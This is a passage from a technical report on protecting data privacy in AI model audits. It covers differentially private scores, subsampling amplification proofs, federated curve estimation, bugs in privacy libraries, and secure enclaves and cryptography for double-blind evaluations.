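| Epsilon | Text messages, plain Laplace | Text messages, their method | Tweets, plain Laplace | Tweets, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.218 | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.343 | 0.029 | 0.108 | 0.063 |
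| 0.25 | 0.372 | 0.054 | 0.211 | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 0.442 | 0.092 | 0.340 | 0.203 |

At epsilon = 1, the private curve can distinguish a good model from a poor one, but on the tweets it could not reliably distinguish two models whose AUCs differ by 0.03. Epsilon here follows the add/remove convention, so a value of 1 guarantees only epsilon = 2 under replacement.

### Test records on many devices

Sometimes no auditor holds all the records. A phone maker may want to know how often a model fails on messages that never leave its customers' phones. Cormode and Markov (2022), in *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers*, analyse this case for M devices with one labelled record each. To estimate the AUC, each device reports only its record's yes-or-no label and which of K score ranges the record falls into. Pairs in different ranges have a known order, and each pair within the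 same range counts as half. Without noise, the error is at most 1/(2K), or 0.01 for 50 ranges.

The amount of noise needed depends on whom the devices trust. With secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the server learns only the sum of the reports. That sum is exact, so it still needs noise. Each device can add a small share before the protocol runs, so that the shares add up to the noise that any exact score would need. If the devices don't trust the protocol either, each must randomise its own report enough to protect it without relying on the others' noise. The table gives the error up to constant factors, assuming that neither label is rare. In the table, h is the number of levels in the hierarchy of score ranges.

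| Protection | Error in accuracy at a fixed threshold | Error in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation, no noise | 0 | 1/K², if scores are spread smoothly |
| Secure aggregation, shared noise | 1/(εM) | (1/ε + 1/K)/M |
| Each device randomises its report | 1/(ε√M) | h/(ε√M) |

On three Kaggle competition datasets of 600,000 to a million rows, Cormode and Markov estimated the AUC to within 0.005 even when every device randomised its own report. They saw good accuracy under differential privacy from roughly 10,000 to 100,000 devices. With only 300 records, as in the hospital, randomising every report adds far too much noise.

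Xu and Cormode (2026), in *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves*, extend the approach to whole curves, including the precision-recall curve, from which average precision comes. The devices send noisy histograms of the model's scores, and the server estimates quantiles separately for the records labelled yes and those labelled no. With Q quantiles, p positive and h negative records, the area between the true and estimated curves is at most on the order of

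1/Q + 1/(pε) + 1/(hε),

apart from logarithmic factors, if scores are spread smoothly and neither label is very rare. They tested the method on datasets of 33,000, 45,000 and 581,000 rows. With about 100 quantiles, the error was often near 0.001 for ROC curves and below 0.01 for precision-recall curves, and it stayed low with noise at epsilon = 1 or less. Adding more quantiles eventually stopped helping because the noise dominated. A competing method that uses evenly spaced thresholds sometimes did better with fewer than 100 quantiles. Xu and Cormode assume that every device follows the protocol, so a dishonest one could still distort the curve.

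### Faults in proofs and software

The guarantee holds only if the proof is correct and the code implements the method correctly. The paper by Stoddard and colleagues contains a faulty proof, though in a part that the ROC method does not use. To select useful features for a classifier, the paper compares each feature's exact count with a single noisy threshold and publishes which counts exceed it. It states that this is differentially private for any number of features. But suppose two features each occur in five records, and we add a record that has only the second feature. The counts become 5 and 6, and the threshold may fall between them. The output "first below, second above" is therefore possible with the extra record but impossible without it, which violates differential privacy for every finite epsilon.

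Ordinary computer arithmetic can cause the same failure in the Laplace mechanism. The proof assumes the noise can be any real number, but a computer stores only finitely many numbers, and the usual way of generating Laplace noise skips many of them. As a result, the set of possible outputs when noise is added to 36/300 can differ slightly from the set for 35/300. If the score is published at full precision and belongs to only one of these sets, a reader can rule out the other dataset. Ilya Mironov described this weakness in 2012.

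For a 0/1 loss, the auditor can avoid the problem by working in whole numbers. It adds a random whole number k to the count of 36 failures, choosing k with probability proportional to exp(−ε|k|), and then divides by 300. Every whole number is a possible noisy count under both datasets, and its probability differs between them by a factor of at most exp(ε). At epsilon = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, slightly less than with ordinary Laplace noise. The noise is zero 46% of the time, but readers cannot tell when. The sampling program must also use exact arithmetic.

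More mundane bugs are common. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. The paper's tool runs a program on two neighbouring datasets with the same randomness. It checks that every step that should not depend on the records behaves identically in both runs, and that the inputs to each noise step differ by no more than the declared sensitivity.

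Several of the bugs could occur in a similar form in an audit. One function in the SmartNoise library clipped the data but computed its result from the unclipped data, so a single outlier could exceed the declared sensitivity by any amount. An auditor who clips the losses but averages the raw ones makes the same mistake. The MOSTLY AI engine applied two noisy procedures to the same column but counted only one against the privacy budget. One setting in Synthcity reduced the noise to zero. The training library Opacus used the exact number of records under a convention that treats this number as secret, which would have been harmless under the replacement convention.

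Missing values can also leak information. If the model crashes on one case, the software may record its loss as NaN ("not a number"). Comparisons with NaN are usually false, so a test for losses above the bound does not catch it, and the average of all 300 losses becomes NaN as well. Adding noise to NaN still gives NaN, so the published score reveals the failure. The auditor should decide in advance that a missing answer counts as a failure. Of the libraries that Cebere and colleagues tested for such inputs, only Google's handled them correctly throughout.

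They recommend established tools such as OpenDP over custom code. An auditor can also apply their method to its own test software by replacing one record, keeping the same random seeds and checking that the other 299 losses don't change. If any do, the set-up has a fault, such as leftover memory. Unchanged losses are only weak evidence that the set-up is sound, because a fault may appear only with other records.

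### How far practice has got

No outside auditor appears to have published a differentially private score for an AI model yet. The closest real examples come from companies that monitor their own products.

When Apple let people in some US states add identity cards to the iPhone's Wallet app, it used differential privacy to check whether the feature worked less well for some demographic groups. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* describes how the phones analysed the data locally and added noise to what they reported. Users had to opt in, and Apple kept the data for at most 90 days. Experts convened by Partnership on AI thought private data collection alone would not be enough to deal with the harms of algorithmic bias.

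Google is building similar systems. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes one for studying how people use generative AI features on their phones, which can also help developers learn how those features fail. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), Google said in May 2026 that Android's SafetyCore, which runs safety classifiers on phones, will use a new private aggregation system to measure how well its tools work. In these cases the company that built the model also decides what to measure.

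## The case for evaluating on a secret random subsample

So far, the noise has had to protect patients whose records the auditor certainly used. Suppose the auditor instead draws 30 of the 300 records at random, tests the model on those alone, keeps the selection secret, and publishes the failure rate with noise. Each patient now has a 90% chance of not affecting the result. Even the 30 in the sample can plausibly deny being in it, because readers cannot tell them from the other 270. If the draw already hides each patient this well, the auditor should need less noise to protect them.

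Researchers call this effect privacy amplification by subsampling. Brown and Choudhary (2026) describe it as extra privacy "for free" in *Lecture 15*, notes for a university course on differential privacy. Subsampling also fits how auditors work, since running and grading 30 cases costs a tenth as much as 300, and an auditor with a million user conversations would test only a sample anyway.

### From an unstated step to an exact formula

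The idea that random sampling can strengthen privacy first appeared in a proof in *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008), a study of what a program can learn from examples under differential privacy. The paper includes an efficient private method for learning parity functions, which means determining whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. The method relied on the privacy effect of sampling, but the paper didn't state that effect separately. Adam Smith, a co-author, stated it as a lemma in September 2009 on his blog, *Oddly Shaped Pegs*. He showed that if an algorithm is private at epsilon = 1, then running it on a random sample that includes each record with probability q makes the whole procedure private at epsilon = 2q.

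Li, Qardaji and Su (2011), in *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy*, gave a sharper rule for any epsilon and delta. For a mechanism with epsilon = 1 run on a tenth of the records, it gives an epsilon of 0.159, where Smith's lemma gives 0.2. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, used a single method to analyse the common ways of drawing a sample. They pair samples from two neighbouring datasets so that the paired samples match as often as possible, and bound the effect of the pairs that differ. They also proved that the main formulas are tight, meaning that no smaller epsilon and delta would hold for every mechanism.

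### The theorem and its proof

Let M be a procedure that is (ε′, δ′)-differentially private on test sets of m records, under the replacement convention. Draw m of the n records at random without replacement, run M on them and keep the draw secret. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, state the theorem in this form: the whole procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the n records, with

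ε = ln(1 + (m/n)(exp(ε′) − 1)) and δ = (m/n) · δ′.

Here ε′ is the guarantee for a patient known to be in the sample, and ε is the guarantee for any patient in the full test set.

To prove it, take two datasets D and D′ that differ only in record i, and any set S of possible results. Let q = m/n, the probability that the draw includes record i. Let a be the probability of a result in S when the draw leaves record i out. This is the same for both datasets, because they agree on every other record. Let b be the probability of a result in S when the draw includes record i from D, and c the corresponding probability for D′. Then

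P(D) = (1 − q)a + qb and P(D′) = (1 − q)a + qc.

If the draw includes record i, the samples from D and D′ differ in that one record, so b ≤ exp(ε′)c + δ′. We can also compare b with a. Take a sample that includes record i and swap that record for a random one from outside the sample. The new sample differs from the old in one record, and it has the same distribution as a draw that left record i out. Therefore b ≤ exp(ε′)a + δ′ as well. If s is the smaller of a and c, both bounds together give b ≤ exp(ε′)s + δ′, and so

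P(D) ≤ (1 − q)a + qs + q(exp(ε′) − 1)s + qδ′.

Since s is at most c, the first two terms add up to at most P(D′). And since s is at most a and at most c, it is also at most their weighted average, which is again P(D′). This leaves

P(D) ≤ (1 + q(exp(ε′) − 1)) · P(D′) + qδ′,

which is the theorem. The swap is the mathematical form of deniability, because it compares a sample containing the patient with one in which somebody else took the patient's place.

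This step fails for some sampling methods. Steinke gives the example of including everyone with probability q and nobody otherwise. Each patient's chance of inclusion is still q, but any result that clearly comes from a real test reveals that everyone was included, so there is no meaningful amplification.

The draw must also not depend on the contents of the records. Suppose the auditor wants to cover older patients, so she draws all 30 records from patients over 80 if there are at least 100 such patients, and from all patients otherwise. Replacing one patient can reduce that group from 100 to 99 and change most of the sample, but the noise is only large enough to hide a change in one loss. The guarantee can then be weaker than if the auditor had not sampled at all.

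### How much privacy the draw adds

| ε′ for the sample | ε for the full set, drawing a tenth (q = 0.1) | ε for the full set, drawing half (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0105 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.620 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 2.36 |

Drawing a random tenth of the records cuts an ε of 0.1 almost tenfold, but an ε of 3 less than threefold. This is because sampling a fraction q of the records multiplies exp(ε) − 1 by q, and exp(ε) − 1 is close to ε only when ε is small.

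Brown and Choudhary use randomised response to explain the case where epsilon is small. The method is then almost the same as reporting the true answer with probability ε/(2 + ε) and tossing a fair coin otherwise. If a person is in the sample with probability q, and the procedure always tosses the coin when they are not, the chance of reporting their true answer without a coin toss falls to qε/(2 + ε), which is roughly what randomised response would give at an epsilon of qε.

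For large ε′, the formula approaches ε = ε′ − ln(1/q). Drawing a tenth of the records therefore never reduces epsilon by more than 2.3, and the limit for drawing half is 0.69. At ε′ = 10, drawing a tenth still leaves an epsilon of 7.7. With so little noise, the result can show that a patient's record was in the sample, so uncertainty about which records were drawn offers little protection.

In the hospital case, Laplace noise for a test of 30 records at ε′ = 1 has a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points. An adversary's confidence in a guess about a patient in the test could rise from 50% to 73% if everyone knew which 30 patients were drawn, but only to 54% if the draw were secret. The auditor could instead keep ε at 1 for the full set and add less noise. A guarantee of ε′ = 2.9 for the sample would then be enough, and the standard deviation would fall by about two thirds, to 1.6 points.

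The bound in this formula cannot be tightened. In an example adapted from Steinke, the auditor publishes only whether the model failed on anyone in the sample, using randomised response at ε′ = 1. If the model fails on none of the 300 patients, the published answer is "yes" with probability 26.9%. If it fails on exactly one, and the sample contains a tenth of the patients, the probability is 0.1 × 73.1% + 0.9 × 26.9% = 31.5%. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1.17, or exp(0.159), which is the most the theorem allows. Publishing the sample's failure rate with Laplace noise gives the same ratio on these two datasets whenever the published value is at least 1/30.

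Li and colleagues point out that a dataset may already be a random sample of a larger group. If the hospital picked its 300 patients at random from 3,000 and kept the selection secret, the auditor could test all 300 and apply the theorem to the 3,000, with q = 0.1. Against hospital staff who know who was picked, a patient in the test set would have only the guarantee of ε′.

### Fixed-size and Poisson sampling

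From 300 records, the auditor can draw exactly 30, or it can include each record independently with probability 10%. The second method, Poisson sampling, gives samples that vary in size, with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5.2. Balle and colleagues show that the same formula holds for both methods, but under different definitions of neighbouring datasets.

Fixed-size sampling suits the replacement convention because swapping one record for another leaves the sample size unchanged. It does not suit the add/remove convention, where the number of records is secret, so the auditor could not guarantee that there are 30 to draw.

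Poisson sampling suits the add/remove neighbouring relation. Because the auditor decides on each record independently, removing record i from a sample leaves a sample with the same distribution as one drawn without i in the dataset, so the proof doesn't need to swap in another record. Balle and colleagues call Poisson sampling "incompatible" with the replacement relation, for which they could prove only a cumbersome bound. The usual conversion from add/remove to replacement still works, but it doubles epsilon from 0.159 to 0.317.

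The hospital's auditor uses the replacement convention, so it should draw a fixed number of records. This also makes the failure rate simpler to compute. Under Poisson sampling with add/remove, the number of tested records is random and confidential, so the auditor would have to account for what dividing by it reveals.

A third method, drawing with replacement, is easy to choose by accident in software. It puts each drawn record back, so the same patient can enter the sample twice and move the average twice as far. Noise scaled to one copy of a record is too small to cover two. For 30 draws from 300 records with Laplace noise at ε′ = 1, Balle and colleagues' bound gives an epsilon of about 0.15 but a delta of about 0.002, far above one in a million.

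### Sampling without noise

The auditor could publish the exact failure rate of the 30 secretly sampled records, without noise, and still satisfy the definition of differential privacy, with epsilon = 0 and delta = m/n = 0.1. Replacing a patient's record has no effect on the published rate unless the draw includes that record, which happens with probability 10%.

But with a delta this large, the guarantee is nearly worthless. Li and colleagues note that any algorithm run on such a sample satisfies it, even one that publishes the 30 cases in full.

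Allowing a larger epsilon does not reduce delta. Suppose the auditor tests the model on a secret random sample of 30 of the 300 patients and publishes the failure rate. An adversary already knows that the model succeeds on 299 of the patients and wants to learn about the last one. A rate of 1 in 30 is possible only if the model fails on that patient, in which case it appears with probability 10%, the chance that the patient is in the sample. Delta therefore stays at 0.1 for every finite epsilon. To reach a delta of one in a million by sampling alone, the auditor would need a million records for every one it tested.

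Li and colleagues show how sampling can replace noise if the auditor also withholds sensitive results. They build on k-anonymity, an older method that publishes records only if each looks the same as at least k − 1 others. They prove that k-anonymity satisfies differential privacy with reasonable parameters if its categories do not depend on the data and it is applied to a random sample. This would rarely help the hospital. A sample of 30 contains fewer than four failures on average, so a minimum count of ten would nearly always suppress the result.

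Li and colleagues warn that guarantees based on an adversary's uncertainty are unlikely to hold after a second release. One result might reveal whether the number of records is odd, and another might reveal whether that answer matches a secret yes/no fact about a patient. Neither result alone reveals the fact to someone who doesn't know the number of records, but together they do. They accept a single release from such a sample, and suggest drawing a new sample from a large dataset for each further release.

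To defend against their own attack on log-loss, Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the host report the score on a random subset of the test set, without adding noise or revealing the subset's size. This stops the attack from recovering every label with one score. If the host scores 30 of 300 records, the score contains no information about the labels of the other 270, and the attacker no longer knows how many records the average covers.

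A developer can still target one patient without knowing the size of the subset. It predicts 1/2 for everyone else, which fixes their loss at ln 2, or 0.693, each. For the target, it assigns a probability of only 10^−15 to "no" and the rest to "yes". If the published score is exactly ln 2, the target was not in the subset. If the target was in it, the score is lower than ln 2 when the label is "yes" and higher when the label is "no". With 30 records in the subset, these two scores would be 0.670 and 1.82.

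One score therefore reveals the target's label with probability 10%, which is the delta of 0.1. If the auditor draws a new subset for each score, ten scores reveal the label with probability 65%.

### Privacy at fixed noise

The amplification theorem compares the privacy guarantee of the same procedure, with the same noise, with and without a secret draw. This is the right comparison for someone who cannot change the noise. Balle and colleagues give the example of data collection in Apple's iOS and Google's Chrome, where the privacy settings are built into the software. Anyone who finds those settings too weak can strengthen the guarantee by submitting only a random sample of the data.

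The hospital's auditor can set its own noise, and it already has all 300 records. Smith described a tradeoff between the extra privacy and the size of the dataset, and a smaller dataset makes an average less accurate. In *Accuracy Gains from Privacy Amplification Through Sampling for Differential Privacy*, Hu, Drechsler and Kim (2021) therefore ask whether amplification can make estimates more accurate. For the auditor, the question is whether a failure rate from 30 secretly drawn records can be closer to the truth than one from all 300 at the same epsilon.

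## The case for protecting the computation with secure hardware or cryptography

Publishing exact scores, adding noise and testing a secret subsample all concern what readers can infer from the published figure. A fourth view is that computing the figure leaks more than publishing it. The failure rate on 300 records carries only about eight bits of information, but computing it through the developer's API requires the auditor to send the developer all 300 complete cases. On this view, the auditor should first protect the computation so that the developer never sees the prompts.

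Bucknall and colleagues make this argument in terms of "mutual privacy". A privacy problem arises when the developer or the auditor needs something the other wants to hide, and it is mutual when this is true in both directions. For example, an auditor may need to know exactly which version of the model it is testing, which a developer may prefer to obscure. The developer doesn't need to read the test questions, but it wants assurance that the auditor stays within agreed limits, and the simplest way to get it is to watch the tests.

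They compare the danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars detected the official test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the air pressure, and let the emission controls underperform at other times. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system under test.

Bucknall and colleagues add that auditors have little power to demand more than a promise not to retain the prompts, because the developer takes part voluntarily and can withdraw.

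Such promises can fail without the developer's knowledge. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes months of prompt theft at companies that host AI models. The security company Dragos planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' prompts to such hosts, reports in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it dropped three of them and stopped listing 125 endpoints as retaining no data, some only as a precaution. These incidents involved hosting companies, so they are not evidence that developers copy test sets.

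Secrecy may limit how much developers can help auditors. After one outside audit, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditor find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the auditor's method. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models. But they argue that auditors could get much of the same benefit from deeper access to the model, and that independence may justify losing the rest.

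### How an enclave hides the prompts

A secure enclave is a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory and proves which software it runs. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the chip's signatures. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Anyone who inspects the memory, even the company that owns the computer, finds only encrypted data.

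Attestation proves which software the enclave is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs these hashes. An outside party can build the same software from its public source code and check that its hashes match the signed ones. It also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

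A double-blind evaluation uses these tools to let a developer and an auditor run a test together without seeing each other's secrets:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the code that runs the model. The auditor prepares its prompts and testing code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
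3. Both parties request an attestation and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model and the test set to work with.
5. Each party uploads its code and data through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whichever party they agreed on, and shuts down.

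The review in step 6 is difficult because the code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each party black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The approved functions are basic operations, such as adding two arrays, that cannot send data out of the enclave. The auditor then knows that the hidden parts of the developer's code cannot pass the prompts to the developer, even without knowing everything the code does.

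### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had put a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, through such a test. PySyft, software developed by the non-profit OpenMined, coordinated the uploads and approvals. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names the auditing institute AVERI as the first evaluator and Singapore's AI Safety Institute as the second.

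AVERI used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered hazards such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context. The model ran in Google's cloud on one NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode, and Intel's technology encrypted the host computer's memory.

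Trask and colleagues report no scores from either test and mention no privacy noise. In the AVERI test, the institute's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers, so individual answers seem to have left the enclave, readable only by AVERI, although the general design sends out only aggregate results.

They also admit that AVERI could not inspect all the code. Removing Google's proprietary components from the software that runs Gemini would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some code was neither open to inspection nor limited to the approved list. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders cannot reproduce the exact builds, because private signing keys go into them. AVERI also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation report.

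This last dependence matters because the usual argument for enclaves assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude against the user. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer that was not supposed to see the prompts. If its verification service had approved the wrong software, AVERI could have sent its prompts to a machine where Google could read them. Nothing suggests that this happened, but AVERI had to trust Google not to do it. An independent cloud provider and verifier would reduce that dependence.

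Using enclaves does not by itself make a host secure. Miller (2026) notes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that one of the three hosts OpenRouter dropped apparently runs models only inside enclaves.

Trask and colleagues expect that models with trillions of parameters will need clusters of enclaves, which they have not yet tried. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by the think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight GPUs. Encryption made ordinary use of the model about 7% slower. The slowdown was about a third with tools that record the model's internal activations, mostly because these tools require more communication between the processor and the GPUs, which the enclave has to encrypt. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, whose enclave service Pour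 Demain used.

No organisation appears to have announced another double-blind test of a proprietary model by early December 2026.

### Earlier systems and the cost of cryptography

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of the procedure that OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's test set. The evaluator could see the model's architecture. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes. Transferring the data, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds, and the parties spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation.

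Legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck in the Gemini test too. Better hardware won't remove it because, as *Auditor in a box* points out, two parties have to agree on what the enclave should do and what happens if it goes wrong, however much they trust the technology.

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform that lets the owners of models and test sets choose whether to trust the developer, the owner of the test set, a third party, an enclave, or cryptography alone. The cryptographic option is secure multi-party computation, in which two computers exchange random-looking messages to compute a result together without revealing their inputs to each other. The table gives the paper's measurements for Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a test set of 5,153 items.

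| Method | Time per item | Data sent for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.0530 seconds | 26 GB |
| Enclave | 0.0535 seconds | 26 GB |
| Secure multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | 199,000 GB |

The enclave added about 1% to the running time, while cryptography made the test about 230 times slower. At that rate, 300 hospital cases would take about an hour and require almost 12,000 GB of communication. Real cases would probably take longer, because the timings are for items of only 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Cryptography also requires both parties to know the model's architecture, and its most efficient versions assume that both follow the protocol.

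Rajore and colleagues also suggest how an outside reviewer could check the quality of a hidden test set. The auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment to each record, which fixes the record's content without revealing it. The reviewer then picks 100 records at random, and the auditor reveals them. If fewer than 95% of the records were sound, the chance that all 100 would pass would be at most about 0.6%. But for the hospital, this would mean showing the reviewer a third of its patients' cases.

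### Accuracy by group without sharing records

Cryptography takes much less computation if the model has already run and the parties only need to add up its results. *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025), from xD, a technology group at the US Census Bureau, describes an example. Suppose an agency wants to know whether its model is less accurate for some demographic groups, but only the Census Bureau knows who belongs to which group.

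The agency lists everyone in its test set by an identifier, with a 1 if the model's prediction for that person was correct and a 0 if it was wrong. The bureau lists the identifiers of everyone in one group. An open-source protocol from Google, Private Join and Compute, matches the two lists in encrypted form, so neither side sees the other's list. Both sides learn how many people are on both lists, N, and the agency also learns how many of those people had correct predictions, K. The model's accuracy for that group is K/N. They repeat this for each group. So far, xD has demonstrated the method only on public data.

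The totals can still reveal information about individuals because they are exact. In xD's slides, Lazovich shows a group of two people with one correct prediction, for an accuracy of 50%. Either person who knows their own result could work out the other's.

A dishonest agency could learn more by choosing which values to enter. If it enters a 1 for one person and a 0 for everyone else, the total shows whether that person belongs to the group. If the software accepts larger numbers, entering 1, 2, 4 and 8 for four people and a 0 for everyone else shows which of the four belong. *Enabling Third-Party Audits of Algorithmic Systems with Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (Walton and Lazovich, 2024) lists privacy attacks among the disadvantages of the private join, along with the amount of computation it requires.

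### Adding noise inside the enclave

An enclave can keep the prompts from the developer, but an exact score computed inside it reveals as much as any other exact score, so the attacks on exact scores still work. Adding noise protects the published score but not the prompts that the developer receives.

The auditor can use both an enclave and differential privacy. In the hospital case, the enclave would run the model on all 300 cases, grade the answers, average the losses, add Laplace noise and release only the noisy rate. The noise needed for a given epsilon is the same as without an enclave. The approved code could also reset the model before every case, so that each record affects only one loss. To verify this, the auditor must be able to inspect the code that runs the model, because restricting it to approved functions that can't send data out doesn't prevent the model from carrying information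 from one case to the next.

This would have required a change to the AVERI test, where people graded the answers outside the enclave. Either a program must grade them inside, or the auditor must add the noise itself.

Developers of privacy software already combine these techniques. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists enclaves, secure multi-party computation and differential privacy among the technologies OpenMined's infrastructure draws on. Oasis Labs' *Privacy-Preserving AI* describes a system built with Meta that combines differential privacy, multi-party computation and range proofs to measure the fairness of AI models. A range proof shows that an encrypted number lies within fixed limits without revealing the number. In the Census example, it could stop an agency from entering an 8 where only 0 and 1 are allowed, so the noise would be large enough to hide any one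 person's entry.

The developer must not draw the noise, because it could then recover the exact rate. The hospital's auditor could safely draw the noise if it already knows the exact rate, but the developer would have to trust the auditor to draw only once. Drawing 20 times and keeping the highest value would raise the published failure rate by about one percentage point on average and weaken the privacy guarantee from epsilon = 1 to epsilon = 20.

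If the enclave draws the noise with code that both parties have approved, neither party can see or choose the noise. Both have to trust the chip maker, the attestation and the enclave's random number generator. They can depend less on the generator if each sends the enclave a secret random string and the code combines the two strings into the seed for the noise. Neither party can predict the seed as long as the other chose its string at random. The enclave could draw a secret subsample in the same way.

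The parties also have to prevent repeated runs. The enclave erases its data when it shuts down, so it cannot count earlier tests on the same records. Averaging the results of 25 runs would cut the standard deviation of the noise to a fifth, and the total epsilon could reach 25. Whoever uploads the records can prevent this by refusing to supply them again, so if the hospital doesn't trust the auditor with the exact losses, it should upload the records itself.

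## Does subsampling make the published estimate more accurate?

Subsampling does not make the published estimate of a failure rate, or any other average loss, more accurate. If the hospital's auditor keeps epsilon at 1 and tests a secret sample of 30 of the 300 patients, sampling error grows because there are fewer patients, and the privacy noise grows too. Amplification lets the auditor run the test on the sample at ε′ = 2.9 instead of 1, but this only partly offsets the larger effect of each patient, since one patient in 30 moves the average ten times as far as one in 300.

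### The proof for Laplace noise

Suppose the auditor draws m of n records, so that q = m/n, and each loss lies between 0 and B. The full set needs Laplace noise of scale B/(nε). The sample needs noise of scale B/(mε′), which is B/(qnε′). Dividing the sample's scale by the full set's gives

ε / (qε′).

The amplification theorem fixes the relation between the two epsilons, which we can write as

exp(ε) = (1 − q) · 1 + q · exp(ε′).

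The right-hand side is a weighted average of 1 and exp(ε′). Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms. Therefore

ε = ln((1 − q) · 1 + q · exp(ε′)) ≥ (1 − q) · ln 1 + q · ln(exp(ε′)) = qε′.

So the ratio ε/(qε′) is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if the auditor tests every record. The amplification theorem can't be sharpened to improve this, because it is already exact for a failure rate with Laplace noise. Allowing a small delta wouldn't help either. If the auditor tests a tenth of the records at ε = 1, a delta of one in a million would reduce the noise by less than a thousandth of a percent, by Balle and colleagues' formula for the Laplace mechanism.

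The table shows the effect of subsampling for 1,000 records, epsilon = 1 and a true failure rate of 20%. The total error combines the sampling error with the standard deviation of the noise, which is √2 times the noise scale.

| Records tested | ε′ | Scale of the noise | Sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00100 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 500 | 1.49 | 0.00134 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
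| 100 | 2.90 | 0.00345 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 5.15 | 0.0194 | 0.126 | 0.129 |

Testing 100 records instead of 1,000 makes the noise about three and a half times as large, but most of the lost accuracy comes from sampling error. At smaller epsilons the noise hardly changes. With epsilon = 0.01, testing a tenth of the records raises the noise by only 4% but still triples the sampling error.

Subsampling does even worse if the auditor wants to know only how the model did on these 1,000 records, not how it would do on the population they came from. The estimate from the full set then has no sampling error, only privacy noise of about 0.0014, while the estimate from a sample of 100 has a total error of 0.038.

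Hu and colleagues make this second comparison and report no gains for the mean. Their numerical results suggested that the sample might need less noise than the full set at extremely small epsilons (about 0.0003 and below), but this must be a numerical artefact because the proof rules it out.

### An exception for medians

The proof relies on the sensitivity of a mean, which is inversely proportional to the sample size. This isn't true of every statistic. If losses lie between 0 and B, replacing one record can in the worst case move the median from 0 to B, however many records there are. A sample's median is therefore no more sensitive than the full set's, so the larger ε′ reduces the noise without any increase in sensitivity to offset it. But noise on the scale of B/ε would swamp the median with or without subsampling.

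Hu and colleagues therefore used smooth sensitivity, which Boyd had applied to the AUC and which reflects how densely the actual data lie around the median. They simulated 10,001 records from a skewed distribution and drew samples of about a tenth. With epsilon = 0.1, the sample's sensitivity was typically 1.28 times the full set's, while ε′ was seven times epsilon, so the noise fell sharply. With epsilon = 1, the sample's sensitivity was typically 4.2 times the full set's and ε′ was only 2.9 times epsilon, so the noise rose. When sampling error was included, subsampling improved accuracy only for epsilons up to about 0.1.

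In a second simulation, the gains lasted up to epsilon = 3. The data formed two separate clusters, with the median at the edge of the gap between them, which made the full set's sensitivity unusually large. Hu and colleagues say that they built the example for this purpose and that a different private method might do better on such data without sampling. This exception might matter to an auditor who publishes a median loss at a very strict epsilon, but it doesn't apply to failure rates.

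### Gaussian noise

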